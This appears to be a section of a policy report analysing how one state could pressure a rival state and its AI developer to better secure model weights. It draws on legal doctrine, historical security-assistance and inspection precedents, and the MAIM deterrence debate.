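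Some governments claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group's attacks. B could try to invoke this doctrine by arguing that A is unwilling to regulate L or unable to make it secure.

*The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the View from Pakistan* says the doctrine is not yet law and that many states, particularly in the Global South, contest it. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, ask whether a few mainly Western states can expand the law in this way.

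Even supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine require an actual or imminent armed attack by a group operating from the territory. The doctrine only helps to decide where a state may defend itself once that condition is met. Without the condition, it would have no sensible limit, because every state that hosts a leading developer would count as "unable" to keep out the strongest spy agencies.

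Israel's bombing of Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025, while Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas, shows how far governments may try to stretch the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, argue that Qatar was clearly not "unable", and that treating mediation as unwillingness would blur the line between diplomacy and support for an attack. Treating lax regulation of a company as unwillingness would stretch the doctrine further, because the company, unlike Hamas, would not have attacked the complaining state.

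The doctrine might matter if a group used a stolen model to launch attacks from servers in A that caused destruction comparable to a bombing, and A refused to act. The doctrine's supporters would then let B strike the group's servers, but not L's. Terranova (2023), who considers AI in the hands of armed groups, would drop the "unable" half, so B could not use force if A was trying to stop the group and failing.

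### The argument for acting before a theft

The best argument for a wider right of self-defence starts from what cannot be undone:

1. The law requires an imminent attack so that states use force only when nothing else will work.
2. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a thief can prepare an attack on a few rented servers, out of sight.
3. B's last chance to prevent a catastrophe may therefore come before the theft.
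4. If A has refused every other remedy by then, B gains nothing by waiting.
5. B may therefore use limited force against L's systems.

Some AI safety advocates already argue along these lines about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Article XII*, part of a draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. The notes to a similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accept narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Both drafts are about stopping a dangerous project rather than responding to weak security at one.

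Legal scholars have also questioned whether an attack must be imminent to justify self-defence. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) would let AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call "highly provocative".

The second step of the argument is true, and it weakens the case for waiting until an attack is visibly under way. But the argument fails for B at the third and fourth steps. There can be a last chance to stop an attack only if someone intends one, and B knows only that L's security is weak. B can also protect itself without A's cooperation by repairing its own software and preparing its hospitals.

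The argument would also justify far too much, because any government that feared theft could use it to strike any leading developer, and A could use it against a company in B. *Retaliatory sovereignty* (Iruobe and Uhumuavbi, 2026), a study of Israel and Iran, finds that states already base claims of self-defence on predicted risks, which stretches the limits of Article 51. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue from the same conflict that a narrow exception has grown into a broad doctrine of preventive force.

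The argument becomes much stronger if B has good evidence that a particular group is about to take the weights, intends to use them for mass killing and could do so within days, while A refuses to intervene. B would then face something close to an imminent attack. That attack would come from the group, so B would have to direct any force at the group and not at L.

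## What happened when states pressed others to secure dangerous things?

State B can offer to pay for better security at L, warn the public that L's security is weak, or close its market. Governments have used all three methods on countries that guarded dangerous things poorly. These methods have worked best on states that were short of money or needed access to a market. None of the four cases examined here involves a private company in a rival great power, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic or DeepSeek.

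### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American senators feared that someone might seize, steal or sell Soviet nuclear weapons. That November, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy the weapons. The programme is usually called Nunn–Lugar, after the two senators who proposed it. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014) quotes a former defence secretary who called it "defense by other means".

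The United States asked the former Soviet states to accept its money, equipment and contractors. It also helped retrain weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. By 2013 it was spending about $1.65 billion a year on such programmes, with a growing share going outside the former Soviet Union.

The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran much of the work, reports that 7,616 warheads had been deactivated by May 2013, or 82% of the target. It also reports security upgrades at all 24 nuclear weapons storage sites on its list. The upgrades are more relevant to AI because they were security measures, whereas deactivating warheads was disarmament. Neither figure shows how many thefts the programme prevented.

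Russia accepted the programme when its economy was very weak. By 2012 it could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors at sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing the money. Washington proposed extending the agreement on mostly the same terms, but Russia let it expire in June 2013. A narrower agreement let work on civilian nuclear material continue with Rosatom, the state nuclear company, but Russia's defence ministry took no part. A year later, after Russia's aggression against Ukraine, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked funds for the remaining work until Russian forces left.

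In the invented case, B could offer $20 million a year to close the security gap, and the nearest precedent for that offer is Nunn–Lugar. But Russia couldn't afford to guard its weapons properly in 1992, whereas a leading AI developer probably can afford better security and chooses to spend the money on something else. A strong host state today is also more like the Russia of 2013, which could do without the aid, than the Russia of 1992.

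The theft of model weights is also harder to detect than the theft of a warhead. A guard can find that a warhead is missing by counting, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Upgrades at L would therefore have to include ways of detecting copying, and B would have more trouble telling whether the upgrades it paid for had worked.

### Helping Pakistan without seeing its sites

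After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration began a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. Sanger and Broad's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) reported that it had cost almost $100 million in six years. According to Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms*, the money bought helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training for Pakistani staff in the United States, among other things.

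Quinn (2007), in *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes*, reports that Pakistan took the equipment but would not say where its warheads were or exactly how it used the equipment. Agence France-Presse adds that Pakistan kept American experts out of its nuclear sites. The secrecy made sense because a list of the sites would help anyone who wanted to attack them or seize the weapons, and Pakistan could not rule out that the United States might one day try.

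The Americans also held back "permissive action links", which stop a weapon from detonating without the right codes. They considered sharing them, but Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) notes that Washington decided its own law forbade this, although it had earlier helped France and Russia with delicate nuclear security problems. According to Dawn, Pakistan suspected that American technology inside its warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". European lawmakers used the same phrase in 2026 about Washington's power over Anthropic's models.

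Nobody outside Pakistan could say how much good the programme did. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," an American official said. Nunn–Lugar's managers could at least count the 24 upgraded storage sites.

Of the four cases, Pakistan's is the closest to the access problem B would face. A would probably refuse to let B's engineers inspect L's defences, for the same reason that Pakistan kept its sites closed. As in Pakistan's compromise, B could still give L security hardware or train its staff abroad without visiting the data centre. L would have to check the hardware for hidden flaws, and B would have to accept that it might never learn whether L had used the help properly.

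### Inspecting foreign airports

American law treats a badly guarded foreign airport as a danger to people flying to and from the United States. The U.S. Code's *Security standards at foreign airports* (2011) sets out the procedure:

1. American inspectors assess the airport, using at least the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body.
2. If security is ineffective, the United States tells the host government what to fix and normally gives it 90 days.
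3. If the problems remain, the United States names the airport publicly and posts warnings at American airports. Airlines must also warn passengers in writing when they buy a ticket.
4. The United States may also restrict the airlines that use the airport or ban the flights. If passengers are in danger, it can act immediately.
5. The public warnings end when the United States decides that security at the airport is effective.

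Inspectors from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) need the host government's permission to visit a foreign airport. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, notes that the TSA has no power to enforce security requirements there. The TSA can offer help, however, and it lent Yemen six hand-held explosives detectors after bombs turned up in air cargo from there in 2010.

Most airports with problems never face a penalty. In fiscal year 2005, inspectors found that 82 of the 128 airports they assessed (64%) missed at least one standard or recommended practice, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2007). The United States publicly named only two, Port-au-Prince in Haiti and Bali in Indonesia.

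The choice depends on how serious the failures are, how dangerous the location is, and whether the host government can fix them. GAO compares two airports that failed the same standard for controlling restricted areas, only one of which faced action. At that airport, guards let in 54 vehicles whose drivers showed only a letter calling them very important people, and officials did not respond immediately. At the other, inspectors found vehicles without proper permits, and the airport director had them removed at once.

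A foreign government could similarly be lenient with an AI developer that fixes a flaw immediately and press one that does nothing. It would need clear criteria to avoid looking arbitrary. In 2011, GAO criticised the airport programme for lacking clear criteria to distinguish a rating of "minor episodes of noncompliance" from the next rating down.

### Lagos, Manila and Caracas

FAAN, Nigeria's airports authority, says that robbers attacked aircraft at the Lagos airport and that American airports displayed warnings about it from 1992. On 11 August 1993 the United States suspended all direct flights to Lagos.

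Travellers quickly got around the ban by flying to London or another foreign city and catching a second plane to Lagos. *Why U.S.-Enforced International Flight Suspension Due to Deficient Foreign Airport Security*, a 1994 law review comment, argues that this defeated the purpose of protecting them and sent American airlines' business to foreign competitors. If B banned L's models, customers in B might similarly buy access through a company in a third country, and L would lose less than B expected.

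The US ban on direct flights to Nigeria lasted more than six years, until 22 December 1999. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Lifting the Ban on Direct Flights*, congratulated Nigeria's new elected government on overhauling airport security. The ban may have helped bring about the reforms, but they came only after a change of government. Security may also not have been the only reason for the ban, since Mail & Guardian's *US Resumes Nigeria Flights* (1999) describes it as a response to the Nigerian military's annulment of the 1993 election. Nigeria still admits US inspectors. Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *United States Transportation Security Administration Conducts Assessment Visit to Lagos Airport* (2025) records a four-day inspection in June 2025.

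Pressure on Manila was a clearer success. In December 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security named the city's main airport in a notice titled *Failure to Maintain and Carry Out Effective Security Measures*. It ordered the usual warnings but did not suspend flights. The Philippines wrote a new security plan, changed its screening procedures and brought in new equipment, according to BusinessWorld's *US lifts security advisory on NAIA*. The United States withdrew the notice in August 2019, after about eight months. The Philippine government wanted the warning lifted, knew what to do, had the means to do it, and could expect the United States to lift the warning in return.

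Venezuela refused to let American inspectors into its airports from 2006. In 2008 the United States warned the public that it could not tell whether the airports were safe, but Venezuela was still keeping inspectors out in 2011. CAPA's *Venezuela* describes how Washington suspended air links in 2019 and American airlines began to return only after Nicolás Maduro had lost power. *National Airlines Wins US Approval to Fly to Venezuela* (Gómez, 2026) reports a further approval in August 2026. If A refused to let anyone assess L, B could likewise tell its public that it didn't know how safe the weights were, but A might not care.

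The United States has a similar power over shipping. Under a 2002 law, the Coast Guard assesses security at foreign ports. If a ship recently called at a poorly protected port, the Coast Guard can refuse it entry or impose conditions, such as extra guards. These conditions follow the ship, so stopping elsewhere on the way is a less reliable workaround than it was for travellers to Lagos.

### Inspections in countries as strong as the inspector

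The airport programme is also the best evidence that powerful states will sometimes accept foreign inspectors. By 2011 the United States had signed arrangements for airport assessments with Russia, India, Britain and Germany, among others, and American inspectors had assessed two cargo airports in China.

These states bargained over the terms, and some of the arrangements limit the number and length of visits. The European Union, whose members had complained about too many inspections, got the Americans to visit each airport at most once every five years. The two sides also set up working groups that would, among other things, let European officials observe inspections of U.S. airports.

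A would probably want something similar, so B might have to open its own developers to inspection. That could make the demand more acceptable, but B would also risk exposing its defences to a rival.

China's acceptance of inspections at two cargo airports doesn't mean that it would accept them at DeepSeek. An airport is much easier to open to foreign inspectors, because thousands of passengers already see its metal detectors every day and airlines need the route. A foreign inspector at an AI developer would see controls that the developer hides even from most of its own staff.

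### Listing countries with weak money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well countries meet them. It puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst offenders on a "blacklist". Much of what it asks countries to do is supervise private companies, mainly banks, so of the four cases, this one is most like a demand that A regulate L.

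The grey list carries no fine. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks and investors treat a listing as a warning and may withhold money, which gives the listed government a reason to comply. She expects this when the assessor is credible and countries compete for capital.

Listing seems to cost countries money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, finds a "large and statistically significant reduction in capital inflows". *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Firms may pull back during the review, before a country is listed, so the whole process could cost more than the listing alone.

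For a country with a yearly GDP of $400 billion, inflows would fall by $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion in a quarter. That is far more than the $300 million a year that better security at L would cost in the invented case, although lost inflows are not the same as lost income. If investors reacted to a list of countries with poorly guarded AI models as they do to the grey list, a host state of that size would have a strong reason to make L improve its security.

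It is less clear whether listing makes governments reform, or why it would. Morse concludes that market pressure increases compliance. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they call a work in progress, report results that cast doubt on the market explanation. Both could be partly right, since a government might reform to avoid embarrassment or please its allies even if investors hardly react. The IMF paper measures money rather than reform, so it can't settle the matter.

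The disagreement affects what B would need to do. If listing works mainly through investors, B needs to persuade banks and funds that L's security is a financial risk to A. If it works mainly through embarrassment, a credible public report might be enough, and B could avoid harming A's economy. Economic pressure also hurts bystanders. For example, the task force's rules have made trade finance scarcer, which has damaged exporters in developing countries.

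Countries already cut off from foreign capital have less to lose from being blacklisted by the Financial Action Task Force. Iran and North Korea have spent years on its blacklist. Great powers can be hard to list because other members need their cooperation or want to avoid a quarrel. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not put it on the blacklist or the grey list. A list of countries with weak AI security would face this difficulty from the start, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers.

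### What the successes had in common

The clearest successes are Manila and the early years of Nunn–Lugar, while the grey list is a less certain one. In all three, the target had something to gain by cooperating and could see how to get it.

| Case | Agreed standard | Assessor with access | Way to end the pressure | Leverage | Position of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar | Terms negotiated with each state | Yes, until Russia restricted it | None needed, since it was aid | Money | Very weak at first, stronger later |
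| Pakistan | None made public | No | None needed, since it was aid | Money and equipment | Weaker than the United States, but able to keep its sites closed |
| Airports | ICAO standards | Yes, if the host consents | Fix the faults and pass a new assessment | Public warnings and air routes | Usually weaker in the cases that led to penalties |
| FATF lists | FATF standards | Yes, through regular reviews | Close the gaps that reviewers found | Reputation and access to capital | Usually dependent on foreign capital |

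An agreed standard helps because the target can't easily dismiss the demand as one rival's opinion. When the United States added more airports to its list of failing airports after Lagos, about 190 countries belonged to ICAO and had promised to meet its standards. B has no comparable standard to hold L to, since no group of states has adopted RAND's security levels.

Both sides need an assessor to tell them when the problem is fixed. Manila could get its warning lifted because inspectors returned to check. A review without access to L's systems would be a poor basis for lifting a penalty.

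B can create a way out without A's agreement by announcing that it will reopen its market once an assessor acceptable to both sides confirms that L can stop criminals and insiders. A vaguer demand, such as "adequate security", would let B keep finding new faults, and L would have less reason to spend money fixing the old ones.

It is harder for B to gain leverage over A or to find A in a weak position. Russia lost interest in American money once it had enough of its own, and the United States could offer Venezuela nothing that made inspections worthwhile. B therefore has the best chance if L earns a lot in B's market, even if A has a large army. Private companies can be easier to pressure than governments because they can calculate the sales they would lose. But if A sees the demand as a threat to its technological lead, it may forbid L to comply or compensate L for the lost sales.

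### The selection problem

The four cases can suggest what helps, but B can't use them to estimate how often pressure succeeds, because all four left a public record and quiet pressure often leaves none. Even the Pakistani programme stayed secret for years, and the New York Times held its story about it for three years at the White House's request. Similar programmes may have worked well or failed badly without anyone reporting them.

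Governments are also more likely to press a country when they expect it to give in, which makes pressure look more effective than it would be against a rival chosen at random. Airport cases can have the opposite bias. The United States leaves some airports unnamed because their managers can fix the problem at once, so the ones it names are likely to be the harder cases.

Some of the strongest effects of pressure may go unobserved. GAO's *Foreign Airport Security Assessments* describes about 600 assessments in 1986 and 1987, only two of which found that an airport fell short of the standards. One of the two countries made corrections, and the United States publicly named the other's airport. Nobody knows how many of the remaining airports had already improved because they feared a warning, and how many would have passed anyway.

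A better test would follow similar airports over time and compare those that received a warning or help with those that didn't. In 2007 GAO recommended that the TSA measure such results, but four years later the agency still wasn't doing so. The official in charge objected that foreign governments decide whether to improve their airports, and that judging the programme by the airports' progress might discourage inspectors from rating them honestly. Inspectors in a similar programme for AI developers would face the same temptation, so the careers of those who inspect L should not depend on whether its security improves.

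## Would pressure improve security or make the rivalry more dangerous?

Pressure can probably get a developer to guard against criminals and disloyal employees, if the complaining state threatens something modest, such as closing its market, and withdraws the threat once the developer complies. Demanding security that could defeat the best spy agencies is riskier, especially if the state threatens sabotage. If the developer met that demand, the complaining state would lose much of its ability to see what its rival is working on, along with the chance to steal a model if it fell behind.

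### What a threat needs in order to work

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop someone from doing something, such as crossing a border, from compellent threats, which are meant to make someone do something, such as leave land they already hold. Compelling is usually harder because a state can't just announce a line and wait, as it can when deterring. It has to set a deadline and often has to start the punishment itself, and the target has to be seen giving in.

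State B's demand that developer L protect its weights better is compellent, because L has to spend money and change how its staff work. B could turn part of the demand into deterrence by barring L from selling its next model in B until L's security reaches level 3. L would then risk losing future sales, which is easier to accept than expulsion from a market where it already has customers.

In either form, the threat needs a clear demand. A RAND level is fairly clear, but it is defined by the kind of attacker the security should stop. Because attackers improve, B also has to set a date for judging whether L has reached that level.

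L must also believe the threat. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out that a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would also harm the side making it. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. B's threat to ban L's models is therefore more convincing if B's companies can easily switch to another model. A threat to sabotage L is less convincing, because sabotage would leave the weights as easy to steal as before. It would also suggest that B's agents can already get into L's systems.

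B must be able to see that L has complied, which is difficult because good security is largely secret. Arms control negotiators have also struggled to verify compliance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban could be summed up in one number, how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They never agreed on it, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from abroad.

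Finally, L needs assurance that the pressure will end if it complies, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give in. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. In the earlier example, a few months' delay at L was worth $2 billion to B's developers, so L could reasonably fear that B would find a new fault after every repair.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a credible promise of restraint. It considers ways for the United States to bind itself, including a mechanism that would automatically degrade some of its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure if it misbehaved. The paper concedes that the United States could train new systems without the mechanism. For a market ban, B has the simpler option of writing an expiry date into the law, so that keeping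 L out after L has complied would require a new vote.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for putting pressure on a rival's AI projects relies on sabotage. The case that Hendrycks and colleagues make for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it could destroy them all.
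2. Rivals will not wait to find out which of these happens.
3. The largest AI projects are easy to disrupt, because they need huge data centres that are hard to defend.
4. Each power should therefore expect its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and hold back.

They think this is already the default situation and want governments to make it more stable, partly by agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means. Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

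1. Spying on a rival's developers.
2. Covert interference with a project, which includes stealing its model weights.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical attacks on its facilities.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

International law forbids the upper rungs in almost all circumstances, and the legality of the lower ones is disputed.

The MAIM proposal is meant to stop bids for dominance, and it does not call for sabotaging a developer because its security is weak. But it says the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", such as inspections. B might try to extend this by threatening L's data centre unless A lets inspectors check how L protects its weights.

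*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that the claim about leverage is circular. B can't credibly threaten to punish A for crossing a line unless B can tell when A has crossed it. But B needs the inspections to tell, and it was supposed to use the threat to get them. To avoid this problem, B would have to threaten something other than the dangerous project, perhaps assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis expects governments to resist that kind of blackmail.

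This circularity is less of a problem for weight security, because B may already know about the fault from what developers publish. But B would still have trouble telling whether L had fixed it, so B would not know when to withdraw the threat.

### Detection, credibility and escalation

In nuclear deterrence, a government can see missiles coming and knows who fired them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI offers no such signal. Models improve in small steps, so a rival can always take one more without giving anyone an obvious reason to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to observe each other's progress as well as MAIM requires. MIRI's essay notes that even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

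Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a usable line can be drawn at the point where large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from there, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat.

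That answer deals well with vagueness but only partly with detection. AI takes over research gradually, so a foreign government might struggle to tell when people had stopped doing an important part of it.

Threats to attack a rival's AI project may also lack credibility. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this objection in a 2025 RAND essay. Mazarr restates it in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might only delay the project. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly.

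Wildeford and Delaney add that a state may be too afraid to carry out the threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need to stop a project completely, because making it slower and more expensive still discourages the riskiest methods. A delay may discourage a cautious government from using those methods, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects to win control of the world.

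The 2025 RAND essay also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence itself and say that clear escalation ladders would reduce it. They are right that governments would spy on and fear one another even without MAIM. But a public commitment to sabotage also puts pressure on leaders to carry it out when the evidence is ambiguous.

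The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, doubts that leaders would have good reason to be so afraid. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive even very advanced AI, because a state can hide, move and duplicate its weapons. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI is still hard to invade or coerce, and has less reason to attack first.

The escalation objection is especially serious for complaints about weight security, because bids for world dominance would be rare, while every leading developer's security is already weak enough to make it a target of such complaints.

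### Why the highest level of security could alarm a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues reject security that could stop a superpower, partly because of its cost and the loss of foreign staff. They also think it would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". As long as B's spies can see what A's developers are doing, B can wait. If A hides and protects its projects so well that B can neither see nor disrupt them, B may decide that it has to act before it is too late.

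Hendrycks and Khoja go further and would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if a state protected its projects heavily and refused every request for transparency. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

B's demand for level 5 therefore conflicts with B's own interests. Tighter controls at L would help keep terrorists out, but they would also keep out the spies who tell B whether A is about to build something dangerous. B would be asking A to close off spying and covert theft on the MAIM ladder, which would leave B with fewer choices short of an open attack if it later became alarmed.

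The conflict is smaller if L protects the model weights while A tells B how many chips a project uses and roughly what it is for. B could then monitor the project without being able to copy the model. Strong protection against theft also wouldn't make the project safe from sabotage, because stopping a large file from leaving a data centre is a different task from stopping harmful data or equipment from entering it.

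But B would still lose the option of copying A's model, which may be the option it values most. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to follow close behind the Americans and make better use of the technology. Under that strategy, spying would be a priority and an attack could be counterproductive. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls weight theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. The reader warns that making weights harder to steal could weaken the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

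None of this applies with much force to level 3, because B's intelligence service could probably still get in.

### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Better security could also make both states hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that A would be $1 trillion better off winning the race to a much more capable model than losing it, provided its lead lasts. If there is an 80% chance that B soon steals the model and wipes out the lead, winning is worth only $200 billion more than losing. If better security cuts that chance to 20%, winning is worth $800 billion more, so A has a stronger reason to race. B does too, because it could no longer count on stealing A's model.

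*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. It calculates V*, the smallest prize for which a nuclear first strike would be worth the risk:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.1, then V* is 910, so the prize would have to be worth about nine times the damage to justify a strike. If D doubles to 200, V* rises to 1,810. More destructive retaliation therefore makes it safer for both sides to wait.

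The paper finds no such protection in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It assumes that a winner who keeps control of its AI leaves the loser with almost nothing. It also assumes that if the winner loses control, the disaster ruins both sides, so the loser gains nothing by having held back. The first assumption depends partly on how secure the winning model's weights are, because a loser who can steal them still has something. Making theft impossible would bring the real race closer to the one in the paper.

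One of several good replies to this argument is that it applies mainly to the highest levels of security. Moving L from just below level 3 to a solid level 3 would stop more criminals, but B's chance of stealing the model would stay close to 80%.

Poor security also creates pressure to hurry. If A expects B to copy each model within weeks, A can stay ahead only by producing the next one quickly. With a secure lead of a year, A could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be nine months ahead, though it might not choose to.

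The invented figures probably also exaggerate the effect. A thief would still need chips and the skill to train the next model, so a theft might not wipe out A's lead. Mazarr also expects advanced AI to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one country wins everything. That would make the prize smaller whether or not the weights were secure. He accepts, though, that leaders who believed in a sudden victory might act on that belief.

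Nobody has measured how securing model weights affects the pace of AI development, and it could speed it up or slow it down. The case that it would intensify the race is strongest if governments make weights very secure without agreeing on any limits to the race.

### Whether a developer could keep out a superpower

The argument about level 5 matters only if a developer can get close to that level. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks developers could protect at least their most important weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he gives up on protecting most research ideas, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because the file is enormous and almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers, can do so without direct access to the file.

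Brundage compares model weights with the secret keys that make online shopping and email safe. Organisations routinely protect those keys while billions of people rely on them, even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. He also points to nuclear weapons, which armed forces have to keep ready for use and safe from theft. For the most sensitive models, he wants several people to approve any transfer of the weights, strict limits on what can pass in or out of the data centre, armed guards, and repeated break-in tests by well-funded teams.

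He accepts that the burden on companies is a serious obstacle. No company could adopt a measure that halved the speed of its research while its competitors carried on as before, so he wants governments and companies to share the expense of developing better tools, such as chips that protect data while processing it. When he wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, those chip features did not yet work at the scale of the largest models.

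Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Brundage less than they seem to. They call it implausible to close every route for espionage by a superpower, while Brundage wants to close one route for a few models. His narrower goal is plausible. No developer has yet shown that it can be achieved, but nobody has made the shared investment he recommended on the necessary scale.

Strict controls would slow safety research as well as product development. Much of that research requires many people to experiment on the newest models, and the controls would limit their access. This is another reason to reserve the strictest protection for the few models whose theft would do the most damage.

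Brundage's goal would also worry a rival less than complete secrecy would. If L guarded its weights very closely but published some of its research and let A describe its projects, B could still form a rough idea of L's progress.

### Help, resilience and common standards

B can also try to make cooperation more attractive. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance or rewards. A state can combine them, but it can't make its projects as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. He notes that most protective measures have little offensive use, which makes them less threatening than new weapons.

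Two RAND proposals from 2026 rely mainly on protection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants the United States to watch foreign projects closely, keep up in AI development and prepare its infrastructure and people to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* also favours resilience over an all-out race, and aims to discourage attacks without disrupting American progress.

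B can make itself more resilient without A's permission. But Mazarr also proposes hardening and dispersing American AI facilities, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja consider provocative. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI will advance. A rival can tolerate a well-defended project that improves step by step, but may panic over one that could produce a decisive weapon next month.

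Help with L's security avoids some of the problems of threats. If B offers to pay for particular improvements, L knows what to do, and B can release the money as the work proceeds. Mueller says rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. But B still needs a way to check the work, and L might delay improvements it would have made anyway, hoping that B will pay for them.

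Sharing defensive research is easier. B could fund and publish some of the protective tools that Brundage wants. L's engineers could inspect the tools before using them, and B's engineers would never have to enter L's data centre.

If L still refuses to act, B may need to threaten L's sales. The threat would be more acceptable if B applied the same standard to its own developers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", a club with common standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. They expect companies to join partly to avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

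Members of a similar club for weight security could agree to buy only from developers at level 3. L would then face a rule shared by many customers, including A's allies, and would find it harder to dismiss the rule as one rival's attempt to slow L down. The club could work even if A stayed out, as long as L wanted to keep selling to the members.

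## What do proposed agreements say about weight security, and could compliance be checked?

Most proposed AI agreements would restrict the training of new models and do little to protect existing ones from theft. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a 2025 proposal, would require developers to undergo security audits but doesn't specify how strong their security must be. A developer at RAND's security level 3 can stop criminals and insiders. Inspectors could probably check for this level without revealing much that would help a thief, but there is no practical way yet to check for level 5.

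### How existing rules protect weapons and nuclear material

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. It requires every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and to take "appropriate effective measures" to account for and secure related materials.

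Each government decides what is appropriate and reports to a committee of the Security Council, which can ask questions and put the government in touch with states that offer help. The committee can't inspect a site without an invitation or punish a state that does nothing. Punishment would require another decision by the Council, where five states have a veto.

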